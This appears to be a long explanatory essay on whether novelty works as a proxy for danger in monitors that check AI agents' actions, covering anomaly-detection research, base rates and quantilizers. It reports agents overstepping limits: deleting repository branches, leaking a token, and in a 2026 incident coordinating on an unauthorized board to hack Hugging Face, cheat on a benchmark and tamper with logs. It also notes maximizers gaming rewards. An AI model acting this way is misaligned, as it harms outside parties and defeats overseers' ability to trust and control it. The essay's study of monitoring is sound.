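# Whether novelty is a good proxy for danger in agent behavior

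## What novelty, danger and a novelty veto are

An AI agent is a program that uses a machine-learning model to choose actions and then carries them out. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs commands, a delivery drone picks a landing spot, and an agent in charge of a company's servers restarts machines, deletes old logs and changes who may log in. Since such actions can do damage before anyone has looked at them, designers often add a check that examines a proposed action or a whole plan before the agent executes it.

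Some checks look for signs of harm directly. Others compare the proposed action with a record of past behavior and hold it up if it is too unlike anything in that record. A designer who relies on the second kind is using novelty as a measurable proxy for danger.

Computer security tried using novelty as a sign of danger long before there were AI agents. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed detecting break-ins by monitoring for abnormal patterns of use, on the premise that exploiting a system's weaknesses means using it abnormally. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), Gates and Taylor reviewed the research that followed and found that it relied on two claims that are easy to confuse, that attacks are anomalous and that anomalous activity is malicious. Neither claim implies the other, so every attack could look abnormal even if almost all abnormal activity were innocent.

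### Danger and novelty

The danger of an action is its expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its badness. In symbols, danger(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × badness(*h*), where *h* ranges over the harms that action *a* might cause. By this measure, a command with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying data worth $1 million is as dangerous as one that is certain to waste $1,000.

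The definition covers mistakes as well as attacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the company's coding agent, lists incidents from an internal log. The agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database. It was overeager to complete the user's task, and nobody had hijacked it. What counts as harm also varies from place to place. Gates and Taylor note that a military site may treat any peer-to-peer file sharing as malicious, while a university may consider it normal.

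Danger comes in degrees, but counting a check's errors requires a threshold that divides actions into harmful and harmless. The count then ignores how severe each harm is, so a check that caught every trivial mishap but missed the one catastrophe would score very well.

Novelty is how much an action, plan, sequence or outcome differs from a stated record or model of behavior, called the reference distribution. The reference distribution may be a recording, such as last year's command logs, or a model of how a familiar or trusted policy would act. That policy is called a base policy if the agent may depart from it only by a limited amount. An action is novel only relative to a reference distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the intended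 operating conditions of a self-driving car developed for the European market. The same sign is ordinary in Shanghai. Novelty also depends on how specifically the action is described, since deleting a file is common but deleting a particular file may be a first.

Researchers sometimes use the terms anomaly, outlier, novelty and out-of-distribution detection interchangeably. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) usefully distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes (e.g. noise in a sensor), from semantic anomalies, which change how the world responds (e.g. a change in a simulated environment's gravity).

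*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) measures novelty and harm separately. A dissimilarity function chosen for the task compares a state of the world with the states experienced so far, and a threshold sets how much difference the task can ignore. Harm is measured by regret, which is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action available. The paper illustrates the two measures with CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. As the strength of the push moved away from the value the agent assumed, the dissimilarity measure rose, but the agent's performance mostly did not suffer. The agent failed only at the extremes, where the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it tipped the pole over at once.

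### Four ways to compute a novelty score

A novelty score is the numerical result of the comparison with the reference distribution. Designers can compute it in several ways, and the choice matters for safety because only some methods can run before the agent acts.

The simplest definition of novelty is low probability. One fits a probability distribution to normal behavior and scores each new action by how improbable it is, for instance by −log *p*. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as a data point in a low-probability region of the distribution of normal behavior.

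Another method measures distance from past examples. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues use a language model to turn a robot's earlier observations into vectors (embeddings), which they store. For a new observation with vector *e*, their simplest score is −max cos(*e*, *eᵢ*) over all stored vectors *eᵢ*, so the score is higher when the most similar past observation is less similar to the new one. The method in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses a similar rule and raises an alarm when the nearest stored example lies beyond a set distance.

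A third family scores novelty by the prediction error of a world model, a model that predicts what the agent will observe next. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, compare the state the model predicts from the agent's history with the state it infers after receiving the new image. When they added lava to a simple grid world, or made the cars invisible in the Atari game Freeway, the model's picture of the scene no longer matched the real one.

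Finally, novelty can be measured by disagreement between models. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train five models to predict the result of an action and take the variance of their predictions. The variance is low where the models have had plenty of data and high in unexplored territory. Although this variance can serve as a safety signal, they used it as a reward to draw agents towards unfamiliar actions so that they would learn faster.

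Disagreement can be computed from just the current state and the proposed action, but prediction error also requires the outcome, so a check based on it can only stop the next action. *TrajAD* (2026), a detector for language-model agents, has the same delay. It treats a thought, an action and the resulting observation as one unit, and if it finds an anomaly at step *t*, it halts the agent before step *t* + 1. A monitor can avoid this delay by judging a simulated outcome. Hodge and colleagues describe a monitor for autonomous ships in which a digital twin (a software replica of the vessel) forecasts the next state and a second model tests whether that forecast is out of distribution.

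A check may also score an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of its actions and observations in a task, because the sequence can be strange even when each step is unremarkable. *TraceAegis* (2025) flags an unexpected order or a mismatch in meaning in the sequence of tools an agent calls. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) scores a multi-step plan for malformed structure and for fit with the task.

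### Why use a proxy at all

Harm becomes apparent after the fact. Boult and colleagues treat this as almost true by definition, since nobody can know the risk of an unknown item until it becomes known, so regret is scored in hindsight. A check could use a drop in the agent's reward as the alarm, but Zollicoffer and colleagues object that in a high-stakes setting it may then be too late to recover.

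The obvious alternative to a novelty score is a harm classifier, a model trained on labeled examples to predict whether an action is harmful. Those examples are scarce. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions had only 52 examples, because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to catch and label it. (Anthropic's own check does the same job as a harm classifier by giving a general language model written rules about what to block.) A novelty score needs only a record of normal operation, which any working system produces every day.

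It can also be fast. Sinha and colleagues ran their detector twenty times a second on a small onboard computer, 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the network. Advani reports 32 milliseconds per check, about 17 to 27 times faster than asking a language model to judge the plan.

But none of the four methods of scoring novelty takes harm into account. A novelty score therefore indicates danger only to the extent that novelty and danger happen to go together in a given setting.

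### Blocking, deferring and logging

A novelty score has no effect until a designer attaches a response to it. The bluntest response is a novelty veto, which blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Deferral hands the decision to a person or to a mentor policy, a trusted policy that takes over from the agent. Logging lets the action proceed and records it for later review.

The robot in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defers by passing control to a human supervisor when a state is too novel or when a separate estimate of its chance of completing the task is too low. Other designs combine responses. The robot in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* tries the simplest remedy first: it pauses and, if the alarm persists, moves slightly to get a different camera view. In the system of Sinha and colleagues, a flag triggers a slower language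 model that classifies the anomaly as hazardous or not, while the robot keeps both a safe retreat and its original plan available. Anthropic's check blocks an action and returns the reason to the agent, which can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

A wrong flag does much more harm in some of these uses than in others. A mistaken log entry wastes some disk space, a mistaken deferral takes up somebody's attention, and a mistaken veto deprives the company of whatever the action would have achieved. A score that is good enough for one use can be useless for another.

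### The four combinations

Novelty and harm can occur together or apart. The server agent gives an example of each combination:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | It copies the customer database to an outside file-sharing site that it has never used before. | It installs a security certificate from a supplier the company signed with yesterday. |
| **Ordinary** | It runs the nightly clean-up of old files on the one night when the only good backup sits among them. | It restarts a web server after a routine update. |

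If the check flags whatever is novel, the certificate is a false alarm, a harmless action that the check flags, and the clean-up is a miss, a harmful action that it lets through. Gates and Taylor complain that researchers acknowledge both kinds of event but give them too little weight. Hoque and colleagues describe a physical version of the clean-up. At "bottlenecks", such as bringing a fork close to a person's mouth, precision matters most even though the robot has been there many times, so they estimate novelty and risk separately.

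A check's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it doesn't flag. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and a miss rate of 17% on the 52 overeager actions. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. To calculate it, an operator needs both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful.

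### An invented example with numbers

Let the server agent take 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful. Let the novelty detector flag 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. These figures are made up, and the 80% is probably generous. An average day then looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 0.8 | about 100 | about 101 |
| **Not flagged** | 0.2 | about 9,899 | about 9,899 |
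| **Total** | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

Precision is 0.8 divided by about 101, or roughly 0.8%. A veto on this score would stop about 125 harmless actions for every harmful one, and a human reviewer would have to check a hundred false alarms a day.

The detector is still useful. A flagged action has about a 1 in 126 chance of being harmful and an unflagged one about 1 in 49,500, so the flagged action is some 400 times likelier to do harm. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 80 (80% divided by 1%), and the absence of a flag cuts them to about a fifth. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so even after a flag they are only about 1 to 125.

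Gates and Taylor distinguished the claim that harmful actions are unusual from the claim that unusual actions are harmful. This detector flags 80% of harmful actions as unusual, but only 0.8% of the actions it flags are harmful.

A designer can roughly choose the false-alarm rate. Sinha and colleagues set their threshold at a quantile of the scores of past normal observations. A threshold at the 99th percentile gives false alarms on 1% of harmless actions, provided that future harmless actions resemble past ones. The designer can't choose the 80% detection rate, which depends on how strange harmful actions look and will fall if the threshold is raised to reduce false alarms. To catch 80% of the harm with half of all flags correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%. Gates and Taylor criticize the research literature for treating rates above 1% as acceptable, and cite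 one detector that its developers credited with catching 99% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 4%. On the server agent's traffic, 4% would mean 400 false alarms a day.

Results on balanced test sets can hide the effect of the base rate. Advani reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on such sets, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of bad cases caught. If half the actions in a test were harmful, the invented detector would have a precision of nearly 99% and an F1 of 0.88, with its two rates unchanged.

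Low precision is a problem for any single signal when harm is this rare, not just for novelty. If the company replaced its detector with a check that had Anthropic's reported rates, it would get 0.83 correct flags and 40 false alarms a day, a precision of about 2%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two rates on different sets of actions.

A novelty score can therefore carry information about danger and still be a poor basis for judging a single action. How much information it carries in practice, and what a designer can reasonably do with it, depends largely on the example's assumption that the detector flags 80% of harmful actions. If harmful actions were no more unusual than harmless ones, the detector would flag only 1% of them, and a flag would give no information about danger. So using novelty as a proxy for danger requires some reason to expect harmful actions to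 be unusual.

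## Why unusual actions are expected to be more dangerous

Four arguments link novelty to danger. Some start from unusual actions and try to show that they are riskier than familiar ones, while others start from harmful actions and try to show that they look unusual. In one respect the direction doesn't matter, because Bayes' theorem gives

P(harmful | unusual) / P(harmful) = P(unusual | harmful) / P(unusual).

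If unusual actions are five times as likely to do harm as the average action, then harmful actions are five times as likely as the average action to be unusual. A good argument that unusual actions are more likely to be harmful, or that harmful actions are more likely to be unusual, therefore shows that novelty carries some information about danger. None of the four arguments establishes how large the factor is, so it has to be measured.

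### Familiar actions have a track record

After the server agent has restarted the same web server a thousand times without a problem, its operators have evidence that restarting it is safe. They have no such evidence about a command that nobody has run before. This argument assumes that someone would have noticed any harm from the earlier restarts, and that the next restart will resemble them. Theorists have proved versions of the argument for idealized agents that avoid unprecedented events.

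If an action does no harm in *n* independent trials, its probability of doing harm is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After a thousand harmless restarts, the limit is about 0.3%. A command that has never been run has no past trials from which to calculate a limit.

Safety engineers reason in a similar way. Hodge and colleagues describe how a developer collects evidence that a system is safe within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers planned for. Outside that domain, the guarantees may no longer hold. They also note that some data are missing because they are too dangerous to collect, and others only because they are expensive. This suggests that an action's absence from a record is a warning if people never tried it because they thought it was dangerous.

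The main weakness of the argument is that rare or delayed harms can be missing from the record. Suppose each restart has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected harm per restart is $1,000, but there is a 99% chance that a thousand restarts will cause no damage. Other harms have already happened but haven't been discovered. Slides from a computer-security course at Stanford, which cite figures from the early 2010s, put the median time between a breach and its discovery at 300 to 400 days or more, so an operator who treated the past year's logs as normal could easily have counted an intruder's activity as normal. A company that is still operating also has no record of a disaster that would have put it out of business, however likely that disaster was.

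A familiar action's long record mainly rules out harms that are frequent and quick to show, and these are often not the worst ones. New actions are no safer, because they can have rare and delayed harms too, along with frequent and immediate ones that nobody has had the chance to observe.

### Learned models are least reliable far from their data

An agent that learns from data typically relies on a model of the world, which predicts what an action will cause, and a model of reward, which estimates how much its users would want that outcome. Both are likely to make larger errors where they have little data. For instance, the server agent may have learned to free up disk space by deleting large old files on machines where all of them were junk. If it is then used on a hospital's server, where the large old files are patients' scans, it may delete them and score the result as a success.

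*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens to agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The agent may reach a state it rarely met in training, or the environment may respond differently than it did in training. A changed environment is particularly dangerous because the agent can be quite confident in a policy that no longer works.

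The errors matter more if the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose it chooses among a hundred actions that are all worth nothing. Fifty are familiar, and its estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. For the other fifty, which are unfamiliar, the standard deviation is 10. The highest estimate will be about 2 points among the familiar actions and about 22 among the unfamiliar ones, so the agent will nearly always choose an unfamiliar action and greatly overestimate its value. The agent therefore tends to choose the actions it is most wrong about, even if unfamiliar actions are no worse on average than familiar ones.

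However, unreliability doesn't always cause harm. In this example the agent only wastes time, because the true value of every action is zero. Prashant and colleagues expect a policy to have "unpredictable outcomes" in a very different environment, but an unpredictable outcome can be fine. Whether a mistake does damage depends on what the agent is working on. A random change to a working database will probably break something, while a badly chosen search query wastes a few seconds.

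Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector that failed to learn one sign because its developers tuned it for the best overall score. The sign was in the training data, so a novelty check would have had no basis for flagging it.

I would expect this argument to be strongest for agents that search hard for high-scoring actions in places where mistakes are difficult to undo.

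### A list of known harms is never complete

Most intrusion-detection systems in use look for known attacks. Gates and Taylor give the example of Snort, a program that compares incoming network traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of particular kinds of malicious activity. Nobody can write a signature for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the first victims of a new attack get no protection. The list of signatures is also hard to keep up to date. According to the Stanford slides, there were 403 million new variants of malicious software in 2011 alone, and zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, last for a median of eight months.

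If a harm classifier for AI agents recognizes only the kinds of harm in its training examples, it may miss damage that nobody thought to label. A novelty detector doesn't need a list of harms, so it could in principle flag an unlisted harm the first time it occurs.

For that to work, though, the unlisted harm has to look unusual in the features the detector measures, so the designer still has to guess what harm will look like. The Stanford slides discuss a detector that looks for odd byte frequencies in network packets. It works only if attacks have different byte frequencies from normal traffic, and the slides question the basis for that assumption. They compare this detector with one that measures the length of inputs to a web application. Length makes sense as a feature because one common type of attack has to send a lot of extra data, but whoever chose it was already thinking about a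 particular type of attack.

Novelty detection's advantage over harm classifiers has also shrunk. A general language model with written rules, such as the one that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode, can use broad knowledge of what a command does, so it may flag a harm that is missing from its rules and examples, even if the command looks ordinary.

### Abuse differs from normal use

Denning hypothesized in 1987 that an intruder has to behave differently from the legitimate user to get something that user doesn't want, such as somebody else's files. If the system's logs capture the difference and legitimate use is regular enough, the intrusion will stand out from a profile of normal use. Denning built such profiles from statistics of logged activity and gave more weight to recent behavior.

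According to Gates and Taylor, her paper explicitly left open whether the method could tell anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies, and whether it would detect most intrusions. They complain that researchers had still not tried to answer these questions 19 years later.

An obvious objection to Denning is that intruders can imitate normal use. Gates and Taylor cite work by Tan and colleagues, who located a detector's blind spots and altered an attack to fall within them. An intruder who knows about the detector has a strong incentive to do the same.

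Another problem with applying the hypothesis to AI agents is that many of their harmful actions aren't abuse. A coding agent that deletes the wrong branches after misreading an instruction is doing its normal job badly, with no hidden purpose that would make its behavior look different. Denning's reasoning therefore applies much better to an agent that an attacker has hijacked, or one pursuing its own goal, than to one that makes an honest mistake.

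### How the hypothesis fared in computer security

Researchers built many detectors on Denning's hypothesis, but by 2006, according to Gates and Taylor, very few had come into widespread use. Those that did run in real networks tended to raise many false alarms and were difficult to tune. Gates and Taylor identified nine assumptions behind the research and disputed all of them, at least for networks:

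| Assumption | Gates and Taylor's objection |
|---|---|
| Attacks are anomalous | Attackers can hide in highly variable traffic |
| Attacks are rare | Hostile scanning goes on constantly |
| Anomalous activity is malicious | Faults, outages and sudden crowds of visitors are anomalous too |
| Attack-free training data exist | Live traffic contains scans and worms, which a detector may learn as normal |
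| Simulated data are representative | The standard data set had too little variety and too few harmless anomalies |
| Network traffic is static | It changes continuously, and differs from site to site |
| False-alarm rates above 1% are acceptable | Even 1% can mean thousands of alerts a day |
| "Malicious" means the same everywhere | It depends on each site's policy |
| Administrators can interpret anomalies | They are too busy with known threats |

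Most of these assumptions came from later researchers. Denning stated that attacks are anomalous, and her method implies that the logs used to build the profiles contain no attacks, but she didn't assume that normal behavior stays the same. Gates and Taylor concede that her central claim may have been correct in 1987, when people mainly worried about intrusions on a single machine.

Scanning data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is good evidence that attacks on networks aren't rare. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the lab's addresses. They made about 8 million connection attempts in total, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. This depends on counting scans as attacks, and someone who counts only successful break-ins could still call attacks rare.

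The claim that anomalous activity is malicious does even worse. One study that they cite, by Lakhina and colleagues, found eight classes of anomaly in network traffic, only four of which were potentially malicious. The others included outages and very large transfers of data. In another study, from 1990, the anomalies on a computer science department's network came from causes such as a malfunctioning device, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. None was an attack. (Gates and Taylor also cite Axelsson's version of the base-rate problem.)

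Gates and Taylor report a test in which Mahoney and Chan limited their detector to ten false alarms a day. It caught 64% of the attacks in a simulated data set but 40% in traffic from their own university, where they had only a few known attacks to test it on. Both figures are well below the 80% in the server agent's imaginary detector but far better than chance, so Denning was at least partly right that attacks look different from normal activity.

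It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to AI agents. Gates and Taylor were reviewing other people's results, and they were writing about networks. But an experiment they cite suggests that novelty should work best where behavior is regular. Maxion and Tan planted anomalies in data sets that ranged from very regular to very irregular, and found that regularity greatly affected how well a detector performed. A server agent that does the same twenty jobs every night is probably closer to Denning's single machine, while a general coding agent, whose users ask for something different every hour, is closer to the networks of 2006.

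In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), one of the sources for the Stanford slides, Sommer and Paxson gave another explanation for the poor results. They asked why machine learning had succeeded in spam filtering and product recommendation but not in anomaly detection. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and it only has to tell them apart. An anomaly detector learns almost entirely from normal activity and has to flag everything else, so it needs a nearly perfect model of what is normal, because any gap in the model causes false alarms.

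Machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than things that don't, as when Amazon recommends products that people often buy together. It is therefore better suited to finding variants of known attacks than completely new ones.

If Sommer and Paxson are right, the argument from unlisted harms has a serious problem, because it relies on novelty detection to catch unknown dangers, and learned detectors are worst at that. Models of normal behavior have improved a great deal since 2010, so the difficulty may be smaller now. But the training data still contain few or no examples of what a novelty detector is meant to detect.

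Even a perfect model of normal activity wouldn't explain what an anomaly means. The slides give the example of an account that fails to log in 10,000 times. Somebody may be trying to guess the password, or the user may have changed it and forgotten to update a script. Both cases could get the same novelty score.

### Agents that hand over when a situation looks unfamiliar

Nasvytis and colleagues expect agents to be safer if they can reliably detect unfamiliar situations, because they can then take contingency actions. Testing this requires comparing outcomes with and without those actions, not just counting how many unfamiliar situations the detector finds.

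*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) made that comparison for video streaming. The agent, Pensieve, had learned to choose the picture quality of each four-second piece of a video based on the state of the network. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that works well on many kinds of network. Each session's score was the total quality of its pieces minus penalties for pauses and abrupt changes in quality.

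They used six sets of network data: recordings of mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four artificial sets. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, which gave 6 tests in familiar conditions and 30 in unfamiliar ones. They also compared three triggers for handing over to the fallback:

- A novelty detector learned a boundary around most of the training data. If recent network speeds fell outside it three times in a row, Buffer-Based took over.
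- Five separately trained agents each proposed an action, and Buffer-Based took over when their disagreement became too unstable.
- Five models each estimated the agent's future reward, with the same rule for disagreement.

To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well in familiar conditions.

In familiar conditions, Pensieve on its own beat Buffer-Based in all six tests. Adding a trigger reduced this advantage, because the agent sometimes handed over unnecessarily, but it still beat Buffer-Based. In unfamiliar conditions, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based. For two of the training sets, Rotman and colleagues show Pensieve's scores on each of the other five, and it lost nine of those ten comparisons. In some cases it did worse than choosing the quality at random.

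All three triggers improved Pensieve's average, median and worst scores over the 30 unfamiliar tests. The novelty detector had the highest average and the highest worst score. Disagreement between agents had a lower average than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions and the threshold had to be set too leniently. Disagreement about future reward gave the highest best score, apparently because it sometimes left Pensieve running in unfamiliar conditions where it was performing well. The experiment therefore supports both the claim that learned policies become unreliable far from their training data and the objection that unreliable policies aren't always harmful.

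This experiment measured the effect of the handover, which a count of detections can't show. But the handover prevented bad video rather than serious harm. Only the situations were novel, since Pensieve always chose its action from the same six quality levels. The result also depended on a fallback that coped well with unfamiliar networks. A server agent halfway through moving a database may have no such fallback, because stopping could lose data.

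More recent work has concentrated on detection. Prashant and colleagues trained several neural networks to reproduce the state changes an agent saw in training. Their detector raises an alarm if all the networks reproduce a new change badly compared with a set of familiar ones. They report up to 17% better detection than previous methods, and a guarantee at a confidence level the designer picks in advance. The guarantee covers recognizing unfamiliar changes, but not how many of those changes would have led to harm or whether stopping the agent would have helped.

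*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a signal that seems more closely related to danger than novelty is. It compares how likely a change of state is with how likely the reverse change is, since changes that are hard to reverse are often more worrying. The comparison brought no additional advantage in detection, and this study too did not measure harm avoided. The paper warns that alarms can't guarantee safety, since a miss may let a hazardous operation continue and false alarms may teach operators to ignore the detector.

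### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and data sets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

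The test asked for hacking, but it was unusual that agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) began to work together. They coordinated over several days on an unauthorized shared message board, and their target was a real company outside the test. One investigator, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". Greenblatt (2026), another investigator, says that about 1,200 agents were on the board and that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

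The behavior in this case was clearly both dangerous and novel. A detector that compared the whole group of agents with earlier runs of the test would very likely have flagged it, but one that looked at one command at a time might not have, since many commands in a hacking test look like hacking.

How novel an action looks also depends on which past runs it is compared with. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent use a message board and access the internet during training runs in May. If the reference distribution had included those runs, the use of a message board in July would have looked less novel.

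Unusual behavior also makes harm easier to prevent only if somebody notices it in time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. At least one agent did recognize the problem. According to its reasoning, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, it concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and decided to stay away. That judgment was about harm and didn't depend on whether the activity was unusual.

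The incident is only one piece of evidence for the proxy, a single case of behavior that was both strange and harmful, so it doesn't show how often strange behavior is harmful. Estimating that would require knowing how many other groups of agents did something equally odd without hurting anyone, but OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at the events of July 7 to 13.

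## What has been proved about agents that avoid unprecedented actions

The argument from track records has mathematical versions. Theorists have proved that, for some idealized agents, limiting how far the agent departs from precedent also limits how much harm it can do, even if nobody has specified what the harm would be. The proofs rely on very different agent designs, each of which has a drawback.

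### Choosing among the best ordinary actions

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximizers, which are agents that always pick the action with the highest estimated utility.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a base policy would take each action. For the server agent, this could be how often human administrators take each action when a disk fills up. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction *q*. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to those probabilities.

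Suppose the server agent has four ways to free up disk space and greatly overestimates the value of deleting the backups. With *q* = 0.1, its choices look like this:

| Action | Estimated utility | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all backups | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Move archives to cheaper storage | 8 | 8% | 80% |
| Delete temporary files | 5 | 30% | 19% |
| Compress old logs | 3 | 61.9% | 0% |

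A maximizer would delete the backups every time. The quantilizer usually moves the archives and deletes the backups 1% of the time, ten times as often as the administrators do.

The factor of ten is a general limit. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action that ranks well inside the top fraction gets *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*. The action on the borderline gets whatever probability is left over, which is no more than that, and everything below gets zero. So for every action

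*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy. The designer doesn't have to know the cost function, because the bound holds for all cost functions. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on cost achieves a higher estimated utility.

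If the base policy causes a catastrophe in one in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one in at most one in 10,000. The rate can get that high only if the catastrophic action ranks in the top 1% by estimated utility, but a designer who distrusts those estimates should assume that it does.

A quantilizer can take rare actions, but it limits how much more often it takes them than the base policy does, and it never takes an action with a base probability of zero. This weakens optimizers' tendency to choose the actions they are most wrong about. If people chose the fifty unfamiliar actions in the earlier example only 0.1% of the time in total, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose them at most 10% of the time, instead of nearly always, as an optimizer would.

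MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Taylor's work, gives the example of a system for curing cancer that could reduce cancer rates by giving people another terminal illness. If the base distribution makes that strategy very improbable, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, however well the strategy scores. The post applies the same reasoning to an agent that might build a maximizer to do its work.

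### Where the quantilizer's limit gives little protection

The limit applies to a single decision. The server agent takes 10,000 actions a day. If each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then each day the agent would have a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% for the base policy.

The problem is worse if a catastrophe takes several steps. Suppose it requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 100, so that the base policy takes all three one time in a million. If each action has the highest estimated utility at its step, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is certain to take all three. It multiplies the probability by 1/*q* at each step, and so by a million over three steps.

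A designer could avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans instead of single actions, which brings the factor back to 100. But a long plan is riskier than a single action even under the base policy. If each action of the base policy has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, a day's plan of 10,000 actions has a chance of about 1%. Multiplying that by 100 gives an upper bound of about 100%, which guarantees almost nothing.

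MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the base policy does an average of $10,000 of damage per decision, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may do $1 million. The result also depends heavily on how the designer specifies the base distribution, which is harder to do when the distribution comes from a learned imitation of people.

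*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a more basic objection, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. The mathematics partly supports this. Quantilizing to the top 1% makes any action at most a hundred times likelier, even a brilliant one with a base probability of one in a million, and a designer who raises that limit for the best actions also raises it for the worst. However, the estimated utilities determine which actions become likelier. If the estimates are mostly right, most of the top 1% will be good actions, and performance can improve a lot while the risk stays well below its limit. The objection is stronger if the estimates are poor, but then there is little reason to quantilize. The post also objects to the amount of computation required, since finding the best 1% of a model's outputs means generating many that the quantilizer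 will discard.

### Quantilizers in simple games

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined when the guarantee helps, first in theory and then in three simulated environments. Specification-gaming is scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer didn't want.

In this theory, an agent's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward *U*, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward *I*, which the designer left out. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution, and Carey assumes that they lose at most *k* points of implicit reward on average. If the implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus *k*/*q*. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer could lose up to ten points of implicit reward, while plain imitation could lose up to one. The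 quantilizer therefore has the better guarantee only if it gains more than nine points of explicit reward over the demonstrations.

The guarantee fails if the implicit reward has no upper limit. The demonstrations' average might then be acceptable only because rare, enormous benefits offset rare, enormous harms. A quantilizer that kept the harms and dropped the benefits could do arbitrarily badly, and only imitation would have a guarantee. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, either imitation or maximizing offers the best guarantee.

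In the first environment, Mountain Car, a car had to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the designer rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the reward was for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, although the designer didn't want the agent to collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey used recordings of people attempting the tasks, with 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the attempts that scored best on the flawed reward, with *q* from 0.5 down to 0.01.

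The maximizers gamed all three rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in every environment.

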